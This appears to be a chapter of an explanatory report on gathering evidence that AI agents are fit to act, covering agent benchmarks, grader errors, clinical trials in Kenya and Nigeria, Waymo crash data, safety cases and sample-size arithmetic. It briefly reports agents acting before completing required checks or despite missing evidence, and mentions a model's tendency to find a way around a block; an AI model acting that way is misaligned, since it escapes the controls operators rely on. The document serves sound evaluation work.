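| Take several actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| All cases | 656 | 67.2% | 65.4% |

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best overall score of the ten. A company that tested it only by asking whether a proposed action was allowed would have seen a score of 97.7%, but the system succeeded in about 60% to 66% of cases when it had to investigate and act.

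When Claude Opus 5 acted in a single-action case, it did so before completing the required investigation 39% of the time. When it completed the investigation first, it always took the correct action. This supports putting the evidence requirements in a gate that can hold an action until the necessary lookups appear in the log.

The failures behind the 67% score are less alarming than they may seem. In 35% of the cases that called for holding back, Claude Opus 5 held back without finishing its investigation, and these runs account for nearly all of its failures in such cases. They harmed nobody, though an auditor might object to them.

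A smaller experiment in the same study also helps explain the gap between judging and acting. In 99 scenarios, agents only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action. When they were given the evidence, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was right 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 99%. When they had to look it up, they were right 95% and 94% of the time. Looking up the evidence lowered their accuracy by only about five points, so much of the larger gap in the main results probably comes from having to construct the action and meet the strict evidence requirements.

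The study also shows why a reader should check which faults a benchmark includes. Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from each of 43 cases and tested three configurations with other models. The agents still acted in 47% to 53% of the runs. A benchmark that injects only timeouts and error messages would miss this weakness, so a high robustness score on it does not show that an agent will stop when evidence is missing.

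### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Measured accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 tasks than on all 50. Calibration also looked better, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right appear overconfident. The verifier-tax experiment used 50 airline tasks, so some of its low airline scores may reflect the same errors, although safe success was also close to zero on the retail tasks.

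Kelly and colleagues audited 251 sets of questions before publication and dropped 115 of them for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the problem. The audit makes the remaining sets more trustworthy, but a benchmark whose makers do not describe any audit may still contain many such faults.

Errors in the answer key also limit how much reliability a benchmark can demonstrate. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, an agent that is always right scores 98%. No score on that benchmark can show that an agent is right 99.5% of the time, the sort of rate an operator may need for payments.

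A grader written in code gives the same run the same grade every time, even if its rules are wrong. SafeActBench's grader at first rejected four valid runs because it handled dates incorrectly, and the researchers fixed this before the main tests. In a later audit of 300 actions, reviewers disagreed with 3 of the 150 that the grader had accepted as supported by evidence and 2 of the 150 it had rejected.

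A language model can grade answers that code cannot, but someone has to check its grades. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that their grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had marked wrong, and it found that about 3% might be defensible. This check could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted, so anyone auditing a benchmark should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their safety results depend on a language model's judgment, which is a reason to treat the fall in rule violations as less certain than the results on consistency.

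### Orders that nobody placed

MedAgentBench, a benchmark for clinical agents, does not carry out the orders an agent submits. The test software checks only that an order is in a readable format and then tells the agent that the order succeeded. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this and explains that restarting the record server after each change would take too long.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on 50 tasks from the benchmark. They ran each model on each task five times under identical conditions at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 1,000 runs. They compared the orders themselves as well as the pass and fail verdicts, which can hide differences between orders.

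The largest differences came from Llama 3.1 8B at the more random setting. In 43 tasks it submitted an order in at least one of the five runs, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others. In 28, a medical code, a recorded value or a dose varied between runs. Yet in 22 of the 43 tasks the benchmark marked all five runs as failures. A single score would not show whether the agent had forgotten a referral or ordered the wrong test, and these faults need different remedies.

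Some differences were only in the address to which the agent sent the order. To test whether this mattered, the researchers sent the same order to two addresses on the actual record server. The server created the order at one address and returned an error message at the other. The benchmark would have returned a success message for both, so the agent would have had no reason to try again. This flaw did not inflate the scores, because none of the 251 passing runs had used an address that the server would reject. It may have lowered them, since an error message could have prompted the agent to correct the address. But a hospital could not learn from this benchmark how an agent reacts when the server rejects an order.

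Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the rates from this study do not carry over to frontier models. They tested two models, with four and eight billion parameters, both compressed to run on an ordinary graphics card. They also found no task in which a model passed every run while changing the medical content of its order. The study shows that agents can fail in different ways and receive the same verdict, but it leaves open whether stronger agents also vary when they succeed.

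*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports much steadier behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, which each passed all 25 checks on information from technical datasheets in three repeated runs. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B passed 23, then 19, then 15. Most of that variation came from a fault in the software that ran the model. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen passed 25, 24 and 24. The test is small and the task narrow, but it shows that an operator may be able to remove a cause of inconsistency without changing the model.

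### Will better models close the gap?

A model that always succeeded would score 100% on both pass@k and pass^k, and would need no separate consistency test. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect model but say it doesn't apply to current ones, since two models with the same accuracy can still fail in very different ways. The newest models they tested are from mid-2026, so later results are a better test of the argument.

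The objection is gaining support on short questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions from Kelly and colleagues correctly in a single run and 97.5% correctly in all of four runs, so its results hardly varied between runs. On the strictest measure, which requires 16 correct answers per set, it scored 92.4%, compared with 83.4% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Individual people correctly answered about 91% of the original questions, one from each set. The benchmark may understate how dependable these models are on everyday questions, because its makers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

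But none of these questions involved tools or a changing database. On the business tasks from Li and colleagues, even Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than half of the tasks in all 20 runs. About 96% of its failures were in tool use, which includes failing to recover from an error or an unsuccessful search. An agent has more chances to go wrong on these tasks than on a question about a picture. The newest models in the comparison by Kelly and colleagues were not tested on these tasks and may do better.

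Small error rates add up over repeated tasks, as they do over the steps of a single task. Neither pass@k nor pass^k measures how much harm a rare failure does.

A newer model does not always do better on a particular job. On the car insurance tasks from Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 63% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 47%. An insurer that upgraded based on general benchmarks, without repeating its own tests, could have ended up with a worse agent.

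## Gathering the evidence for a deployment claim

Before upgrading, an insurer can test a new model on the insurer's own cases to find out whether it performs worse than the current one. The number and kind of cases needed depend on what the insurer wants to claim afterwards. A deployment claim is a statement that a given agent, with given safeguards, is fit for given actions under given conditions. Testing can settle such a claim only if someone can name in advance a result that would show it to be false.

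### A claim that could turn out false

No test can disprove the claim "Our agent pays invoices accurately", because it leaves open which invoices and how accurately. The hypothetical wholesaler could commit to a narrower claim.

| Part of the claim | The wholesaler's version |
|---|---|
| Actions | Releasing payments of up to €2,000 |
| Population | Invoices in euros from suppliers registered for at least six months, against an open order |
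| Conditions | The supplier register, the order system and the bank's lookup service are all working |
| Version | A named model version, prompt version and set of tools |
| Safeguards | The automatic checks, the list of approved accounts and a daily cap of €10,000 |
| Tolerated error rate | Fewer than 1 wrong payment in 200 over the next three months, and none to an unapproved account |
| Present practice | On the same kind of invoice, the accounts team makes 1 wrong payment in 100 and takes four days |

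The tolerated failure rate of 1 in 200 matches the 99.5% success rate behind the €2,000 cap. The other rows limit what the evidence covers. An invoice in dollars is outside the claim, so the agent has to hand it to a clerk, even if it did well on invoices in euros.

The last row takes extra work because few companies know how often their staff make mistakes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. If the wholesaler has counted only the errors that suppliers complained about, it has underestimated its staff's error rate. Planting the same errors in both queues would give a fairer comparison.

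The claim also has to match how much the system does by itself. Ye and colleagues sort medical systems into four levels: those that explain, organise information, recommend, or act under supervision. They treat evaluation as a way to show that a system is sufficient for a defined purpose at one of these levels. Each level has the unsolved problems of the levels below it as well as new ones, so good recommendations alone do not show that a system is fit to act.

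A precise claim can still be impossible to test directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a coding agent, including any updates, must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. If the agent takes 30,000 actions in that time, the limit allows each one a risk of only about 1 in 300 million.

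### What each stage of evidence adds

An operator can gather evidence in stages, starting with those in which a mistake does no damage.

| Stage | What the operator does | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Runs the agent on old cases with known answers | A first error rate on real inputs | How people and systems respond to the agent |
| Fault injection | Plants errors, outages and forgeries in a test system | How the safeguards handle rare events | How often those events occur |
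| Shadow running | Records the agent's proposals on live cases without carrying them out | Performance on today's mix of cases | What the actions would have caused |
| Supervised live use | Has a person approve each action | Real effects, delays and workload | What happens without that person |
| Sampled review | Checks a random share of the agent's actions afterwards | An error rate for actions nobody approved | Errors too rare for the sample |
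| Controlled trial | Assigns cases at random to the agent or to present practice | Whether outcomes improve | Rare harms and later versions |
| Monitoring | Tracks errors and complaints while the agent is in use | Changes in the cases or the agent | Harm that nobody reports |

Replaying old records takes little effort, but the known answers include only the errors that somebody noticed at the time. Replay also fails when the agent does something new, such as asking a supplier a question that nobody asked last year, because the old records contain no reply.

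Reading whole runs can reveal more than counting right answers. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These shares are rough because a single model did the annotating. A text search of the raw logs gave firmer evidence that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, a content filter had stopped the lead agent and the surrounding program had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A company that scored only the answers would have blamed the model for this fault in the program.

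Fault injection can provide evidence about events that are too rare to wait for. Pan and colleagues regard it as a form of accelerated testing, in which engineers put a product under extra stress so that it fails sooner. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 of the wholesaler's invoices comes with a forged change of bank account. At 1,000 invoices a month, the company would see one about every five months, but it can plant 300 forgeries in a test system in an afternoon. If the checks stop all 300, they probably miss fewer than 1% of such forgeries, which means fewer than 1 in 500,000 invoices would lead to a wrong payment this way. Showing this by observation alone would take about 1.5 million invoices.

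This shortcut depends on the planted forgeries resembling real ones and on the estimate of 1 in 5,000. The wholesaler cannot multiply the miss rates of safeguards that share a weakness, for the same reason that multiplying fails for a robot's two sensors.

In shadow running, the wholesaler compares each of the agent's proposals with what the accounts team did. Someone who doesn't know which decision came from the agent should settle the differences, and should also check some cases where they agreed, since both may be wrong. Supervised live use, like the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, measures the agent and the reviewer together. To measure the agent alone, the operator has to save each proposal before the reviewer changes it.

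For payments, even a controlled trial is fairly cheap. A program randomly assigns each eligible invoice to the agent or the accounts team, and the company later counts how many suppliers in each group received the right amount on time.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent fails on each case with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound on $p$ after a clean run is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

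$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

In Utah, each drug group needs 250 prescriptions to leave the first phase. If all 250 are free of errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1.2%. An agent with an average error rate of 1% would still have about an 8% chance of completing 250 cases without an error.

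| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The wholesaler can therefore test its limit of 1 in 200 within about a month. To test a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would have to run its entire volume for two and a half years without an error.

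These numbers assume that cases are independent, but 50 invoices from one supplier may all succeed or fail for the same reason. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of cases in each cluster and $\rho$ is how strongly outcomes within a cluster resemble each other. The number of cases divided by $D$ gives the equivalent number of independent ones. With 90 cases per cluster, a correlation of only 0.006 gives a design effect of about 1.5. The 250 clean cases then count as 167, and the bound rises to 1.8%.

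Sampling can also miss rare errors. If the wholesaler checks 100 of its 1,000 monthly payments, its chance of meeting an error that occurs once in 500 payments is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 18\%.$$

In more than four months out of five, the review would find nothing. The company would have to check about 1,500 payments, or 15 months of samples, for a 95% chance of finding an instance of the error. It could shorten this by checking more payments of the kinds most likely to go wrong, but it would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

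A month may also have no reported errors because it is too recent. A supplier who was underpaid may not complain for six weeks, so the wholesaler should wait that long before counting a payment as correct.

### When experts approve and patients do not benefit

All these calculations need a definition of failure. Operators often count disagreement with an expert as failure, because an expert can judge a case in minutes, while an outcome may take months to appear. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how much the choice of definition matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

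A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The feedback never affected treatment, so the study resembled shadow running. The study covered 660 visits. Because of a software error, physicians initially always saw the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings from the 491 visits after the error was fixed.

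Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes afterwards preferred the assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of these conditions.

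A likely reason is that outside reviewers, like those in Utah, see only the information that somebody collected. However, missing symptoms were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians' narrowed only slightly.

Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that would bring their plan closer to the physician's.

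A deployment claim should state an outcome for the patient or customer wherever the operator can measure one. A physician who has met the patient can still be wrong, and even a correct decision may not change the outcome, because many patients recover anyway or never take the drug. In finance, an auditor may agree that a payment matched its order while the supplier waits for money that went to a closed account.

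### A live trial in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model by measuring patient outcomes. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and is not a physician. The tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open a red alert but may ignore its advice, and the tool takes no action itself.

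*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gathered its evidence in stages. Penda's quality team first audited 100 random cases from an early version of the tool. One lacked enough information to judge, and none of the other 99 responses was unsafe. By the formula above, that result is consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 3%. Penda then redesigned the tool, partly because officers had used it in only about 60% of visits, and tested the new version before a larger comparison.

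That comparison covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. A language model that graded visits put the fall in treatment errors at 22%, so the apparent benefit depended on the grader. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

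*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than patients, to work with or without the tool, because an officer who used it for some patients might apply its lessons to others. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit or a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients, and a panel of physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

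Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show a benefit, and it made a large one unlikely. Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, so here too expert ratings improved without a demonstrated improvement in patients' outcomes.

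The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent patients, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates. Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 patients per group, or 7,000 in all with a design effect of 1.5. They aimed for 9,000, partly to allow for patients they could not reach later. A fall from 2% to 1.5% would have taken about 32,000.

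Severe harm is even rarer. There were 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths during the trial, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool. The researchers say a study of such events might need more than 100,000 patients, and they warn that the lack of a difference does not prove the two kinds of care are equally safe.

None of this would carry over to an agent that acted on the advice itself. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. An autonomous agent would have followed more of the good advice, but it would also have carried out all of the unsafe or inappropriate advice.

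### Rare harms and Waymo's crash record

The largest public record of machines acting without supervision comes from driverless cars. Waymo's cars are not language-model agents, but their record shows how much experience it takes to measure rare harm. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo. They had been in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while average human drivers on similar streets would have had about 58.

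Human drivers have such a crash about once every 5 million miles, so a company needs roughly 14 million miles without one just to show its cars are no worse. Waymo's cars had no such crash in either of two cities.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |

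The clean record in Atlanta alone could come from cars that are worse than human drivers, whereas the same count of zero in Los Angeles shows that the cars are much better.

Comparing fatal crashes takes even more miles, and Waymo acknowledges that it does not yet have enough to compare them separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round figure for illustration, Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars were no worse.

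Waymo publishes these comparisons itself, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion from earlier data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, reports its study of about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. In Austin, where the sample was small, their rate was 4% higher.

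The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they are required to report crashes but not miles driven. The list of invented legal citations also lacks the total needed to calculate a rate. Operators of language-model agents should therefore publish how many actions their agents take as well as how many go wrong.

### Safety cases

No company will run an agent for 300 million cases before deploying it, so claims about rare harm need an argument as well as a count of cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure, in which an argument connects each claim to smaller claims or to evidence. The wholesaler's safety case might rest on four smaller claims.

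| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes only to approved accounts | The agent's login cannot add accounts, and the checks stopped 300 forgeries | A clerk approves a forged change |
| The agent does not pay twice | Tests with timeouts, and a replay of last year's duplicates | A clerk pays the same invoice by hand |
| Other errors are rare | 600 clean payments in live use | Suppliers start to use a new invoice format |
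| Any loss stays small | The bank enforces the daily cap | A second agent pays from another account |

The last column lists what safety engineers call defeaters, facts that would undermine a claim even if the evidence for it is sound. The people who build an agent have reasons to overlook them, so somebody else should look for them too. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited outsiders check that the evidence is genuine and the argument complete.

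A company can write the argument before it has the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* does this for its coding agent when a manager must decide whether to fund more work. The case argues only that the company could show the agent is safe to deploy once the controls exist and the tests meet their targets. If no affordable test could support one of the claims, the company learns this before spending the money.

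### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before live use begins, an operator should decide what would end it. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend pausing or ending the trial. The researchers had to report every serious event to the board within 48 hours. They set no formal rule for stopping early if the results were good, reasoning that the tool only advised clinicians. When an agent acts directly, no clinician reviews its decisions first, so its operator also needs automatic stopping rules. The wholesaler might disconnect its agent after a single payment to an unapproved account, and pause it for investigation after three smaller errors in a month.

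Rules against stopping too early matter as well. Suppose an agent's true error rate is exactly 1 in 200, so that it has a 5% chance of getting through 600 payments without an error. If the wholesaler restarts the count after each failed test and makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one is clean is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The company could then truthfully report 600 error-free payments and still mislead readers. To avoid this, it has to set the number of payments in advance and count every error. It may restart the test after changing the agent, but it should still report the earlier failures.

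### What a model update does to old evidence

Test results apply only to the configuration tested, so they can be out of date by the time they are published. When Agweyu and colleagues published their trial, newer models had long since overtaken GPT-4o, the model they had used. They describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer versions to do better, which is plausible, though their trial cannot show it.

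Testing can take longer than the time between model updates. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, a wholesaler that needs 30 months to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 will never finish testing any version. Since vendors can change a model without notice, the wholesaler should ask for a fixed version and have its program block payments if the version changes unexpectedly.

Some evidence remains valid after a model update. If the agent's login cannot add bank accounts, a new model using that login cannot add them either. Tests of the daily cap and the duplicate check also remain valid as long as nobody changes that code. The model's error rate and its tendency to find a way around a block need new tests. This is a strong reason to rely on safeguards outside the model for the most serious harms.

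Running the old and new versions on the same saved cases reduces review work. If they propose the same action on 980 of 1,000 invoices, a clerk has to review only the other 20 to see which version did better. The new version can then run in shadow mode for a few weeks before going live with a lower payment limit. The team also needs to add new cases regularly, because if it keeps adjusting its prompt to pass the same 1,000 invoices, it will eventually fit the agent to those invoices.

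Waymo combines miles from many software releases in its crash record, because each release alone has too few. The record therefore describes the average performance of past versions. To decide whether a new version is ready, the company tests it against acceptance criteria before release. The crash record is evidence that this testing works, since a long series of releases has performed well on the road. A company that updates its payment agent often could make the same argument, but only after it has approved many versions and tracked how each one performed.

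### Where present care is poor

Present practice continues while a system is being tested, and in some places that practice is bad. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. They also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, which means many patients die from poor care rather than a lack of care. AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient.

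Michigan Public (2026) describes how waiting can affect one child. A clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart problem. She said that without it, the child "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the same choice for driverless cars. In the model, deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an obvious interest in this result. The comparison also depends on the cars already being safer, which an operator without evidence does not know.

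A hypothetical clinic makes 100 treatment errors a month, and its managers believe a tool would prevent 13 of them. If they are right, waiting 30 months for more evidence would allow 390 avoidable errors. But the tool might instead add 30 errors a month because staff trust it too much. Starting now is better on average only if the chance of that is below about 30%.

The Nigerian study is a reason not to assume that the chance is low wherever care is poor. The health workers' own plans had serious shortcomings, yet the model's advice made little difference. Patients with poor care may also be less able to get help if a tool harms them.

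The clinic can gather evidence with less delay by starting small. If it can train only a few staff each month anyway, it can choose at random who gets the tool first and compare their patients with those of the other staff. Nobody waits longer than they otherwise would, and managers learn within months whether the tool is preventing errors or adding them. The clinic can also limit the tool to giving advice at first, so that a clinician can reject a bad recommendation.
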